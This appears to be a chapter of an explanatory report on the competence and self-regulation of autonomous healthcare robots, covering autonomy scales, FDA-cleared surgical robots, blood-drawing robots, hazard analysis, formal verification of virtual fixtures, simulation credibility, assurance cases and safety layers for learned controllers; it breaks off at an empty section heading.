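# Competence and self-regulation of autonomous healthcare robots

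## What does it mean for a healthcare robot to be competent?

A healthcare robot is a powered machine that senses its surroundings and moves under computer control to treat or assist patients, or to fetch and carry items for staff. Many make only the movements a person directs. Some now do part of a job alone, such as milling a knee bone to a planned shape or drawing blood from an arm.

A healthcare robot is competent if it has a demonstrated ability to do a specified task, under specified conditions, with specified rates of success and harm. Someone has to establish this before a hospital lets the robot work autonomously. Tests cannot cover every patient, so a robot that acts alone will eventually meet a case outside its demonstrated ability. It then depends on self-regulation, which means monitoring its own condition and performance and adjusting, pausing or handing over the task in response.

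### The kinds of robot

Surgical robots hold and move instruments in or on the patient's body. The best known is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, whose instruments reproduce the hand movements of a surgeon sitting at a console. Other surgical robots cut bone or aim needles according to a plan based on the patient's scans.

Rehabilitation robots support or move a weakened limb. Powered prostheses, which replace a lost limb, raise similar problems. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues point out in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* that in surgery the user is the surgeon and the target is the patient, who is often sedated, whereas in rehabilitation the patient is often both user and target. Unlike a sedated patient, a person learning to walk again can at least tell the machine to stop.

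Care robots help people with daily life at home or in a care home. Hospital delivery robots carry medicines, linen and specimens and do not normally touch patients, so the main risks are collisions and wrong or late deliveries.

Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives two examples of automatic therapy devices: insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery, and implanted cardiac devices that detect and correct abnormal heart rhythms. Few people would call either a robot, but they are a useful comparison because they repeatedly make treatment decisions with no clinician in the room, often while the patient sleeps. Stopping is also not the simple fallback for these devices that it seems to be for a robot arm, because an insulin pump that stops delivering insulin changes the patient's treatment.

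### Six levels of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy measures how much of the deciding and acting it does itself. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed the scale that most later writers start from. Engineers already had such levels for self-driving cars, but nobody had defined them for medical robots.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A remote-controlled surgical arm that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
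| 1, robot assistance | The person keeps continuous control; the robot guides or steadies | A "virtual fixture", a software boundary that constrains where the surgeon can move the tool |
| 2, task autonomy | The person starts a specific task and watches; the robot performs it | Sewing a running suture where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the person selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts itself |
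| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no person | A robotic surgeon able to perform everything a general surgeon does |

Yang and colleagues considered the last of these science fiction. The clearest division on the scale is between levels 1 and 2, because there the operator stops steering continuously and starts giving discrete instructions. The higher levels are harder to tell apart. The leg prosthesis, for instance, fits level 3 only loosely, because its wearer does not approve a strategy before each stride.

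A grade also applies to a task more than to a machine. Moon Surgical's Maestro system, one of Agler's examples, moves a camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre of the picture, while the surgeon performs the operation. Even a single task can be divided into functions. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, describe an international technical report that grades a system on four of them: generating an option, selecting it, executing it, and monitoring the result. A robot might do all of the executing but none of the selecting. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly objects that a single label can hide who sets the goals and who may override the system.

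### What has reached the operating room

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) counted the surgical robots that the FDA cleared for sale in the United States from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records from three FDA databases, last searched in December 2023, and found 49 robots with a computer-controlled part that moves an invasive surgical instrument. They excluded robotic radiotherapy and focused ultrasound, which need no incision.

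Their scale adapts Yang's and applies levels 1 to 5. Its level 0 means surgery without a robot, so a remote-controlled machine such as the da Vinci counts as level 1. Attanasio and colleagues put it at level 0. The two reviews therefore disagree less than they appear to when one places most commercial robots at level 0 and the other at level 1.

Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. Lee and colleagues found none at level 4 or 5. The level 3 devices were these:

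- TSolution One, from Think Surgical, produces a plan fitted to the patient's anatomy and then mills the bone for a hip or knee implant while the surgeon watches.
- iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, from Biobot, proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy, which the surgeon can change, and positions the needle guide.
- ARTAS iX, from Venus Concept, picks out and harvests hair follicles for transplant, adjusting as the patient moves.

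None of them has to cut through soft organs, which shift and deform as they are cut. For this reason, Attanasio and colleagues call planning for soft tissue an open challenge.

The counts in Lee and colleagues' review only weakly support the trend toward greater autonomy that they see in their results. The FDA first cleared two of the three level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015. Going by the clearance years in the review, 30 of the 34 robots that were new since 2015 were at level 1. The evidence for a trend is therefore three new level 2 robots, two from 2017 and one from 2023. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying clinical test data: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1.

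The count is now almost three years old. *J&J enters US robotic surgery market after device gets marketing authorization* (Singh, 2026) reported that Johnson & Johnson's Ottava arrived in July 2026 and that Medtronic's Hugo had won approval in 2025. Both are surgeon-operated rivals to the da Vinci and would add to level 1. Monogram Technologies' knee-replacement robot, which the company describes as semi-autonomous, received clearance in March 2025. According to Zimmer Biomet (2025), which bought Monogram, a clinical study of a "fully autonomous" version began in July 2025, and MedTech Dive reports a planned launch in late 2027 or early 2028. Zimmer Biomet also calls the technology "surgeon-guided", so "fully autonomous" should not be taken to mean level 5.

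*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from 2026, still relies on Lee's figures and repeats that no level 4 or 5 device has reached clinical use. Whether that is true depends on who assigns the levels. *Surgery 4.0* puts laser eye surgery at level 4 because the lasers carry out a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters. It also puts robotic bone milling at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* gives level 2 to robots that prepare the jawbone for an implant according to an approved plan. A supervised machine that cuts bone to a plan can therefore be at level 2, 3 or 4. The higher grades should be read with some suspicion, and always together with the task being graded.

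### Competence as a claim with four parts

Even if people agreed on a robot's grade, the robot might still do the job badly. Saying that it does the job well is a separate claim, which must specify the task, the conditions, a success rate and a harm rate.

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon closes the cystic duct, the narrow tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct, with small clips and then cuts between them. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its robot can place one of these clips (the figures here are invented). The task starts when the duct is exposed and the surgeon has marked a point on the screen, and it ends when the clip has closed across the full width of the duct at that point. The conditions are adults having planned surgery, a duct 2 to 5 millimetres wide and free of scar tissue, no visible bleeding, and one particular camera and clip applier. The robot succeeds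 at the first attempt in at least 98 out of 100 cases, and it tears the duct or clips something else in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

A claim of competence is meaningless if any of its parts is missing. A 98% success rate in healthy ducts is not evidence of how the robot will perform on an inflamed gallbladder, where the duct may be swollen and hard to tell from nearby structures. The robot may perform well there, but nobody has shown that it does. The robot's operating conditions are the patients, anatomy, equipment and surroundings for which it has been shown to perform well.

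Success and harm should be measured separately because a robot can fail without hurting the patient, or pass a test and still cause harm. If a surgical clip falls loose and is retrieved, the robot has failed but the patient is uninjured. A clip closed fully across the main bile duct could severely injure the patient, yet it would pass a carelessly written test of clip closure.

The FDA's August authorization of the Aletta, a robot that draws blood from the arm without hands-on help, is an example of such a claim (FDA, 2026). The robot handles the task from finding a vein to putting on the bandage. It is authorized for adults in outpatient settings, under a supervisor who is trained in drawing blood and may oversee up to three machines at once. The FDA describes its results as comparable to or better than those of trained staff "when it proceeds with a stick", and device-related adverse events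 as uncommon and mild.

The Aletta, a blood-drawing robot, does not attempt a draw if it finds no suitable vein. Dark Daily (2026) reports a trial with 1,633 patients in which the first needle stick succeeded 94.5% of the time when the robot had identified a suitable vein. Vitestro (2026), the robot's maker, announced the trial's publication in *Clinical Chemistry*. The success rate covers only patients whom the robot accepted. If it turned away one patient in ten (a hypothetical rate), about 85 of every 100 patients would have blood drawn at the first stick. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) notes that staff have to deal with anyone the device screens out, which in this example would be the ten patients it turned away.

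Being able to decline a procedure is a strength in a needle robot, but it also lets the robot partly set its own operating conditions. A robot can raise its success rate simply by refusing more people, so a claim of competence should include how often it declines. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery and training, recommends that each automated function also come with its operating domain, its uncertainty, its failure modes, a named supervisor and a plan for handover, which is the transfer of control to a person along with the information that person needs.

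### Why autonomy is a poor guide to competence

A robot can have either autonomy or competence without the other. The da Vinci surgical robot makes no decisions itself, but an operation with it may go very well because the surgeon is skilled. A delivery robot may plan its entire route and still fail whenever it reaches a lift door.

The Aletta is hard to grade because it seems to fit two levels. It performs one narrow task that a person starts, which sounds like level 2, but it also chooses the vein and decides whether to go ahead without anyone's approval, which sounds more like level 4. Whatever the grade, a purchaser would still need to know how often the needle misses.

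The highest level of the autonomy scale does require some competence. Yang's level 5 robot can do every procedure a general surgeon does, and Lee's must handle every adverse condition without help. No robot on the market is close to meeting either definition. At levels 2 and 3, the grade indicates almost nothing about quality, and Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure. A level 3 robot in a living room has little in common with a level 3 robot in an operating theatre.

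### Verification and validation

Engineers show that a system is competent through verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its written specification. Validation checks that a system which meets its specification also does what patients and clinicians need in real use.

For the clip robot, the specification might require the clip to land within one millimetre of the mark and close with a certain force. Suppose the robot meets both requirements every time on a test rig, but the engineers chose the closing force for thin, healthy ducts, and some patients have duct walls thick enough for bile to leak past the clip. The robot has passed verification but failed validation, because the specification itself is wrong. Further testing against that specification would not reveal the fault.

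Agler's list of ways to reduce the risks of autonomy includes both verification and validation. Bench tests and precision tests are mostly verification, while clinical studies and human factors tests, which examine how people use the device, are mostly validation.

### Two ways to fail

A robot can act when it should not. Agler warns that autonomous systems may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or an unexpected patient state, and that a machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it. Attanasio and colleagues partly explain this by distinguishing automatic from autonomous behaviour. An automatic system makes small adjustments to a fixed routine and fails when conditions vary more than those adjustments can handle, while an autonomous system can make a new plan. This lets a robot attempt more cases, including ones in which nobody has tested it.

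A robot can also harm a patient by failing to act. The clearest examples are therapy devices such as the implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. It can injure a patient with an unnecessary shock, but the patient can die if it withholds a necessary one. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through closing a clip may put the patient at more risk than one that finishes or lets go. Even a delivery robot does harm by waiting behind a parked trolley if the drug it carries is urgently needed. Stopping is therefore not always the minimum-risk state, which is the reachable state in which the patient and bystanders face the least danger.

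Designers have to trade these failures against each other whenever they set a threshold. The Aletta's needle detaches if the patient moves too much, so someone had to decide how much movement to allow. A strict limit stops some draws that would have gone fine (engineers call these nuisance stops), and the patient may need a second needle, while a loose limit leaves the needle in a moving arm. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but shifting the limit reduces one only by increasing the other. A low harm rate is therefore weak evidence of competence unless the maker also reports how often the robot abandoned a procedure.

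## How can designers check a robot before it meets a patient?

Before a robot operates on anyone, its designers look for ways it could cause harm, check that the design prevents them, and use the results to argue that the robot is safe enough to use. The checks range from analysis on paper to operations on live animals, and each leaves gaps.

Cutting tissue beside an artery is a useful example for these checks, because a mistake of a few millimetres can cause serious bleeding. In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon has to clear fat and membrane from around the cystic duct and a neighbouring artery before placing any clips. Suppose a robot did part of this clearing by itself, along a line the surgeon had marked on the screen. The robot and its figures are imaginary.

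### From a hazard to a measurable limit

A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. Here the harm is bleeding, and the hazard is that the active cutting tip comes so close to the artery that the robot cannot reliably avoid it. Several things could cause this hazard. The camera system may place the artery a millimetre from its true position, or the tissue may spring back when the blade releases it and pull the artery with it. The arm may overshoot. A nurse may have fitted a longer tip than the one in the software's settings.

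The designers turn the hazard into a safety requirement that the tip must stay clear of the artery whenever it can cut. To be testable, the requirement needs a minimum distance, and a simple way to set one is to add up the errors. Suppose the camera system locates the artery wall to within 0.8 millimetres, and the tissue can shift by 0.5 millimetres between two images. The arm takes a tenth of a second to react to a stop command, so a tip moving at 5 millimetres per second travels another 0.5 millimetres before it starts to brake, and 0.2 millimetres while braking. The minimum distance is then 2 millimetres. At 20 millimetres per second, the tip would travel that far in the reaction time alone, so the requirement must also limit the tip's speed.

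Designers can now test whether the robot meets the requirement. They may also find from the number that the plan is impractical. If most of the tissue to be cleared lies within 2 millimetres of the artery, a robot that keeps to the limit will leave the job unfinished, so the designers will need a better camera system or will have to leave that tissue to the surgeon.

### Broken parts and working parts

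The older way of finding causes is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the robot's components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effect on the patient. They usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection to decide what to fix first. If a joint sensor in the cutter drifted, the tip would go to the wrong place. A second sensor on the same joint would reveal the drift.

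Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at identifying how parts can fail, but weaker at identifying how a patient can be hurt when every part works as intended. For example, an assistant might pull the gallbladder to one side to improve the view, moving the artery with it just after the camera has taken an image. The camera delivers its images on schedule, the planner uses the latest one, and the arm follows the plan accurately into the artery.

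The engineer Nancy Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) explains how it works for robots that a surgeon operates remotely. The analysts define the accidents, hazards and safety constraints, then draw the system as a hierarchy of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands and uses feedback to update its model of the situation. Accidents can happen when the controller bases a command on a model that no longer matches the patient. The analysts therefore ask of each command when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, or to give it too early or too late.

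The command "continue cutting" is dangerous whenever the artery has moved since the cutter's last image. The cutter must therefore switch off if its latest image is more than, say, 50 milliseconds old, or if someone moves the tissue. An FMEA might well have missed this requirement. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an STPA of a robot for breast imaging, recommends turning the results into similar measures, such as timing limits and confirmation steps, worded so that a team can test them.

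STPA also treats people as controllers, who may get late or unclear feedback or misunderstand what the robot is doing. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) applied it to a robot that hands medicine to patients, examining each part of the task for user actions that could create a hazard. The paper says STPA also covers the hazards that traditional methods find. This seems optimistic, since an analyst thinking about control loops can easily overlook a worn bearing. STPA also gives no failure rates. A careful team would use both kinds of method, but still could not be sure its list of hazards was complete.

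### Proving that a tool stays inside a boundary

Once designers have a precise requirement, they may be able to prove mathematically that a model of their design meets it, which is called formal verification. The proof covers every case the model allows, including those that no one has tested.

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) applies this to an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull, where important nerves and arteries lie close together. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University, which had built the robot. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together, so the robot assists and does not cut autonomously. But its controller, like the imaginary cutter's, has to keep the tip out of a forbidden region.

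Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a working volume with flat boundaries. In the middle of the volume the tool moves freely. Within a distance *D* of a boundary the robot resists movement towards it, and at the boundary that movement should stop. In experiments, an early version of the controller did keep the tool from crossing. However, it slowed every movement near a boundary, including movement away from it, so the designers wrote a new rule that reduces only the part of the movement perpendicular to the boundary:

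new velocity = *v* − (1 − *d*/*D*)(*v* · *n*)*n*

Here *v* is the velocity that the surgeon's push would otherwise produce, *d* is the distance to the boundary, and *n* is a vector of length one perpendicular to the boundary. (*v* · *n*)*n* is the part of the velocity perpendicular to the boundary. The rule removes none of this part at distance *D*, half at *D*/2, and all of it at the boundary, where the tool can still slide along it.

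The team wanted to prove that if the tool starts in a safe place, it stays in one at every moment, however the surgeon uses it. To state this mathematically, they needed a model that combined software, which acts in steps, with a tool that moves continuously. They used differential dynamic logic, a language devised by team member André Platzer. The model represents the surgeon as a force that can change in any way from one step to the next, so a single proof can cover every possible movement of the hand.

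In the team's first model, the robot responded instantly, and they could prove it safe with a single boundary. They could not extend the model to any number of boundaries because the language did not support this. A computer would have had to run a whole program at every instant, which no computer can do. This drew their attention to the delay in the real control loop, which was up to 18.2 milliseconds. A fast enough tool can cross the slow zone before the robot reacts. If the zone were 1 millimetre deep (an invented figure), a speed of 55 millimetres per second would be enough.

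The team redesigned the controller to calculate, at the start of each step, where the tool could go before the next one. It distinguishes seven kinds of path. Four stay clear of the boundary, so the robot does not intervene. For the other three, it slows the tool just enough that the path touches the boundary without crossing it. With this change, the team could prove that the controller was safe for one boundary, even accounting for the delay.

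The proof failed again with several boundaries, and this exposed a more surprising flaw. When two walls meet at an acute angle, the tool can slip out through the edge where they meet. The controller removes the tool's movement into the first wall, which leaves it sliding along that wall towards the second. The controller then removes the movement into the second wall, but the movement that remains can carry the tool back through the first. The designers had known that the calculation behaved oddly at acute angles but were not sure whether this mattered in practice. The flaw is relevant to the cutter because the fork of a branching artery forms this kind of corner.

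The team fixed the design by slowing the whole movement again, as the early version had, but only when the tool is heading mainly towards a boundary. Slowing the whole movement for one boundary cannot undo the slowing already applied for another. The team proved the new design safe for any finite number of flat boundaries at any angle in three dimensions. The proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

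The new rule introduced the corner flaw, so the early experiments could not have found it. The designers changed the rule to make the robot easier to handle and made the robot less safe without noticing. Hospitals and manufacturers should expect software updates to cause similar problems, which is a reason to repeat checks even after a change that looks harmless.

### What the proof depends on

The proof applies to a real robot only if the robot matches the model in every way that matters. The delay must never exceed the stated maximum. The model also treats the scale between the surgeon's force and the tool's speed as constant, although it varies on the real robot. In *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013) also assume that the low-level control circuit is fast and accurate enough that its errors don't matter.

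For surgery, the most important assumption is probably that the boundaries are in the right place. A separate tracking system locates the patient and the tool, and the model has no term for tracking errors. If the tracking is off by 3 millimetres, the controller will keep the tool's tip inside a volume that is misplaced by 3 millimetres. The boundaries also have to be flat and stay still while the tool moves. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) points out that simple flat-sided regions are often adequate but are inadequate around complicated anatomy, and proposes boundaries built from detailed surface models of the patient. The proof for the skull-base robot does not cover these boundaries.

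A programmer can also implement a proven algorithm incorrectly. *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* lists a separate proof for part of the software that surgical robots run on, showing that its components exchange data without corrupting it. The property proven for the algorithm covers only safety, so a robot that never let the tool move would satisfy it.

*Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* proves that a controller keeps a tool within an allowed distance and orientation relative to a beating heart. Such proofs are rare for surgical robots because, according to the paper, these systems are too complex for most formal methods.

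### Simulators, phantoms and animals

Much of what the cutter has to deal with, such as smoke from the blade or membrane that tears, is hard to include in a proof, so designers need to test for it in conditions more like surgery.

A simulator is a program that imitates the robot and the tissue. The cutter could make 100,000 simulated cuts in a few days, and the designers could simulate faults too dangerous or too rare to wait for, such as a frozen camera image at the moment the artery moves. But the designers can only find problems that follow from what the programmers put into the simulator. If the simulated artery never moves when the assistant pulls on the gallbladder, 100,000 safe cuts are no evidence that the robot can cope with a moving artery.

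A phantom is an artificial body part, made from silicone or gel, for example. The designers know exactly where they placed the artificial artery, so they can measure the tip's distance from it to within a fraction of a millimetre. They can also make 50 identical phantoms and see how much the results vary. Phantoms are therefore good for checking the 2-millimetre limit. They are less good for checking whether the camera system can recognise an artery, because real tissue is wet and shiny, and fat may hide the artery.

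Tissue from a slaughterhouse solves some of these problems because it looks and tears more like a patient's tissue and varies from one animal to another. But it does not bleed or move with breathing, and it becomes stiffer or softer with storage. A team can pump coloured fluid through the artery to make leaks visible, though this does not reproduce clotting.

In a live animal, the tissue moves with every breath, and a nick in an artery floods the camera's view with blood. Only a live-animal test can show whether the robot still works when its own mistake has made the picture worse. If the animal recovers, the team can also look for damage that appears later, such as heat injury to the duct. Because animals suffer or die in these tests, teams use few of them, and a few successes provide little evidence about rare accidents. The animals are also usually young and healthy, so operating on a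 pig's gallbladder doesn't show how the robot would handle the scarred and inflamed tissue of a patient who has had gallstones for ten years.

### How far to trust a simulation

Testing on animals and phantoms is expensive, so designers may be tempted to rely more on simulation. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much to trust a simulation of a medical device. Its main idea is that this depends on what the simulation is for.

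A team using the standard first states the question it wants answered and exactly what part the simulation will play in answering it. It then judges the risk of relying on the simulation, which depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. If the cutter's designers use the simulator only to choose which phantom tests to run, those tests will probably reveal a mistake. If they use it in place of phantom tests, a mistake could affect a patient, so they need much stronger evidence that the simulator is right.

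Some of that evidence concerns the program itself, such as whether it solves its equations accurately. The rest comes from comparing its predictions with physical measurements. The designers could pull on real tissue with a known force, measure how far the artery moves, and check whether the simulator predicts the same distance. The comparison also has to be relevant to the intended use, because good agreement on healthy pig tissue at low speed would not justify trusting the simulator on inflamed human tissue.

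Checking can continue after the robot is in use. The project *A Framework for Validation and Monitoring of Robotic Surgery Systems* planned to assess reliability with simulations before deployment, then reassess it with data from working robots. That data would help with the simulator's weaknesses, but would reveal them only once patients are involved.

### Comparing the checks with each other

Designers can check a robot with a formal proof, which covers every case in a simplified model of the world, or with physical tests, which cover only a few cases but in the real world. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) suggests checking the same requirement with proof, simulation and physical tests, and investigating every disagreement between the results, an approach it calls corroborative verification and validation.

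Researchers tried one way of checking a robot on BERT 2, which handed an object to a person in a manufacturing task. The robot was supposed to let go only if its sensors showed that the person was looking the right way, had a hand in the right place and was pulling on the object. A care robot that passes a cup or a medicine bottle to a patient has to make much the same decision.

The formal model gave a success rate of 100%. In simulation the robot failed in 20 of 100 attempts, mostly because the object slipped out of its hand, which the team had not considered. They then tested the grip on the real robot, which dropped the object only 3 times in 100. When ten volunteers each took the object ten times, the handover succeeded in 88 of the 100 attempts.

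The team then looked for the causes. The simulator had placeholder values for properties such as the object's weight and material, which made slipping too common. Even with the measured sensor error rates, the formal model still gave almost 100%, because it repeated each sensor reading until the result was correct. The measured rates were for a whole handover, not a single reading. With that corrected, the model gave 90.0%, then 88.0% after the team added dropped objects and a software fault. The improved simulator gave 87.8% over 500 runs.

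The best argument for the method is a software fault that appeared in one of the 500 simulations. The robot's control program crashed because the motion planner did not respond in time and the programmers had not provided for this. The fault had not appeared in the volunteers' 100 handovers, and the formal model did not include it until the team added it.

The close agreement at the end is less impressive than it looks, because the team had adjusted both models to fit the volunteers' results and they were bound to come out near 88%. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the match in the overall rate overstates the simulator's accuracy, since the simulator was further off on individual kinds of failure. Comparing the models with a new group of volunteers would have been a fairer test.

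Corroboration also fails if all the checks share a mistake. If the cutter's designers assumed a still artery in both the proof and the simulation, the two would agree, and the designers would discover the problem only when they tested the cutter on moving tissue. They therefore have good reason to include at least one test whose conditions they did not build themselves.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists extending the method beyond narrowly defined collaborative tasks as an open problem. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous environments, suggests limiting the work by saving the strongest methods for the components whose failure would matter most. For the cutter, this would mean using proofs for the part that stops the blade and only tests for the part that draws the display.

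### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

By this stage the designers have a list of hazards, one or two proofs and many test results. None of these shows on its own that the robot is safe to use, so the designers connect them in an assurance case, which is an argument for that conclusion with evidence for each claim.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes SACE, a method for building one. SACE comes from the University of York and first appeared in 2022, and a July 2026 update mainly revised its verification stage. It has 31 activities in eight stages, and the table shows roughly what each stage would involve for the cutter.

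| Stage | For the imaginary cutter |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Planned operations on adults, with the artery visible and no bleeding |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The artery moves while the robot is cutting |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Keep 2 mm away, move slowly near the artery, and cut only with a recent image |
| 4. Safety requirements | The camera system locates the artery wall to within 0.8 mm; the arm reacts within 0.1 seconds |
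| 5. Design | Show that the chosen camera, planner and arm can meet these requirements together |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Smoke from the blade covers the lens |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Bleeding starts, or the robot reaches scar tissue |
| 8. Verification | Choose, justify and carry out the proofs, simulations and physical tests |

Most stages come with an argument pattern, a template that the designers fill in for their robot. The top pattern starts from the claim that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. It divides this into two claims, one about operation within the intended context and one about operation outside it. For operation within the context, the designers argue that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario, because the safe operating concept covers them all and the robot satisfies the concept. They then repeat the argument for each level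 of the design, from the whole robot down to its subsystems. At every level, they must support each requirement with evidence or pass it down to the next level.

The patterns also mark where designers need to give reasons for believing a claim, including at the list of hazards. Besides attaching their STPA results, the designers have to explain why they think the analysis found the important scenarios, for instance because surgeons reviewed it or because later animal tests turned up nothing new. This explanation is useful because a missing hazard would undermine everything below the list in the argument, yet the argument would still look complete.

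Unusually, SACE has a separate branch for operation outside the intended context, which includes both planned periods when a person takes control and times when the robot leaves that context by accident. Designers first assess what would happen if the robot carried on. They must then show that it can recognise the limits of its operating conditions, move in and out of them safely, and follow a strategy for minimising risk while outside them. For the cutter, they would need evidence that it detects bleeding soon enough and that its response is safer than continuing. Working out how a robot can detect such problems and how it should respond is hard, and SACE does not provide the solutions.

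SACE does not define how safe a system must be. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition already exists, and note that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent one without autonomy. SACE also covers only the work before deployment, and leaves the details of machine-learned components to a companion method called AMLAS.

An assurance case can also go out of date. If the manufacturer replaces the camera, the 0.8-millimetre figure may no longer hold, and someone has to find every claim that depended on it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that people still do most of this maintenance by hand and that the work is costly and prone to error. Its framework is meant to keep the assurance case current while a robot is in service, but its example, a nuclear inspection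 robot, covers only the design stage.

Researchers have made more progress in producing the evidence automatically. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) use templates to turn structured requirements into mathematical statements. Software then checks these against a model of the robot's control program, and the results go into the assurance case as evidence. After a design change, the team can run the checks again. This reduces clerical mistakes, but if the original requirement was wrong, the software will still only check whether the robot meets it.

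### Controllers with no complete specification

These methods work best when someone has written down what the robot should do. Nobody has done this for a learned policy, which is a controller trained from data or demonstrations. Suppose the cutter used a neural network, trained on recordings of surgeons, to turn camera images into movements. Its designers trained the network because they could not specify the correct movement for every possible image, so they have very little to verify it against.

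*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as finding the right level of description. A goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to write as mathematics. Individual pixels are precise, but nobody can state a useful safety rule in terms of them. The paper proposes using something in between, such as a map of the objects in view and the relations between them. Designers can reason formally about a statement such as "the blade is 4 millimetres from the artery". But that statement is only as reliable as the network that recognised the artery, and the paper accepts that such descriptions would have to include their uncertainty.

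Surgery is a particularly difficult case because cutting and pulling on tissue involves a lot of physical contact. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) surveyed safety research on robots that carry out long sequences of manipulation. They separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and find weak formal support for long tasks with this much contact.

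In *Design for Interpretability*, Fiazza and Fiorini argue that designers of surgical robots should use black-box methods only as temporary aids during development, so that people can know in advance what the robot will do in any given error condition. That would make certification much easier. But hand-written rules have trouble with soft tissue, which is a large part of why researchers turned to learning, and a ban on black-box methods might exclude the robots that cut best.

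The 2021 white paper is more permissive. It allows learned components but says that a simpler "governor" should check their output before it reaches the motors. Designers then need to verify only the governor, which may be small enough for a proof.

### A verified layer around a learned controller

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, built a safety layer of this kind for surgical robots. If the learned policy proposes a movement that violates certain constraints, the layer replaces it with the closest movement that satisfies them.

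The main constraint uses a control barrier function. This is a number *b* that is positive while the tip is outside a no-go zone and falls to zero at the zone's surface. For a spherical zone it is the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius. The layer requires that

rate of change of *b* ≥ −*γb*

where *γ* is a positive constant that the designers choose. When *b* is large the tip may approach quickly. As *b* shrinks, so does the permitted rate of approach, until at the surface the tip cannot go any closer. The effect resembles the slow zone in the skull-base robot, and it works whether the movement came from a surgeon's hand or a neural network. If the condition always holds and the tip starts outside the zone, it stays outside. For the cutter, the designers could surround each stretch of artery with a cylinder 2 millimetres wider than the artery on every side.

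To apply the condition, the layer has to predict how the robot will move in response to a command. Hu and colleagues trained another neural network for this, using 100 demonstrations of each task. They measured its largest prediction errors and tightened the condition to allow for errors of that size. They also added a constraint that keeps the robot close to positions that appeared in the demonstrations, where the predictions should be most reliable. Using the tightened condition and this constraint, they prove that the robot remains safe.

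The layer was tested on four practice tasks in a simulator, including picking up a needle and moving a block between pegs, and on a research version of the da Vinci. Without the layer, policies often entered the no-go zone in every trial of the tightly constrained tasks. With it, the violation rate was close to zero and the robot still usually completed the task. This improvement required no understanding of what the policy had learned.

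The theorem implies that there should be no violations. If any remained, some assumption must have failed in the tests, most likely the one about prediction error, because errors can exceed the largest one a team has measured. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the layer's formal guarantee depends on an empirical estimate. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, makes a similar point about barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. A guarantee for the exact function extends to an approximation only if someone separately checks that the approximation satisfies the required condition. The survey mentions experiments that skipped this check.

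When Hu and colleagues raised *γ* from 5 to 25 in one test, the average safety margin fell by about half. High values let the robot approach so fast that it may not be able to make up for delays, while very low values can prevent it from doing its task.

Even a layer with perfect predictions would leave important risks uncovered. The no-go zones in these experiments were fixed spheres and cylinders. An artery moves, and the robot has to find it first. If the camera system mistakes the artery for a strip of fat, the layer will guard the wrong place. The constraints also apply only to the position of the tip. The robot could still tear the artery by pulling on the tissue around it, damage the duct with heat from a permitted distance, or cut the wrong membrane while staying outside every forbidden zone.

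The constraints may also conflict. If the demonstrations always approached an artery from one side, there could be positions near it where every movement breaks either the no-go zone rule or the rule about staying close to the demonstrations. The theorem applies only while a permitted movement exists, so designers would have to decide separately what the robot should do when there is none.

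## What have trials of autonomous surgery shown, and how many would be enough?

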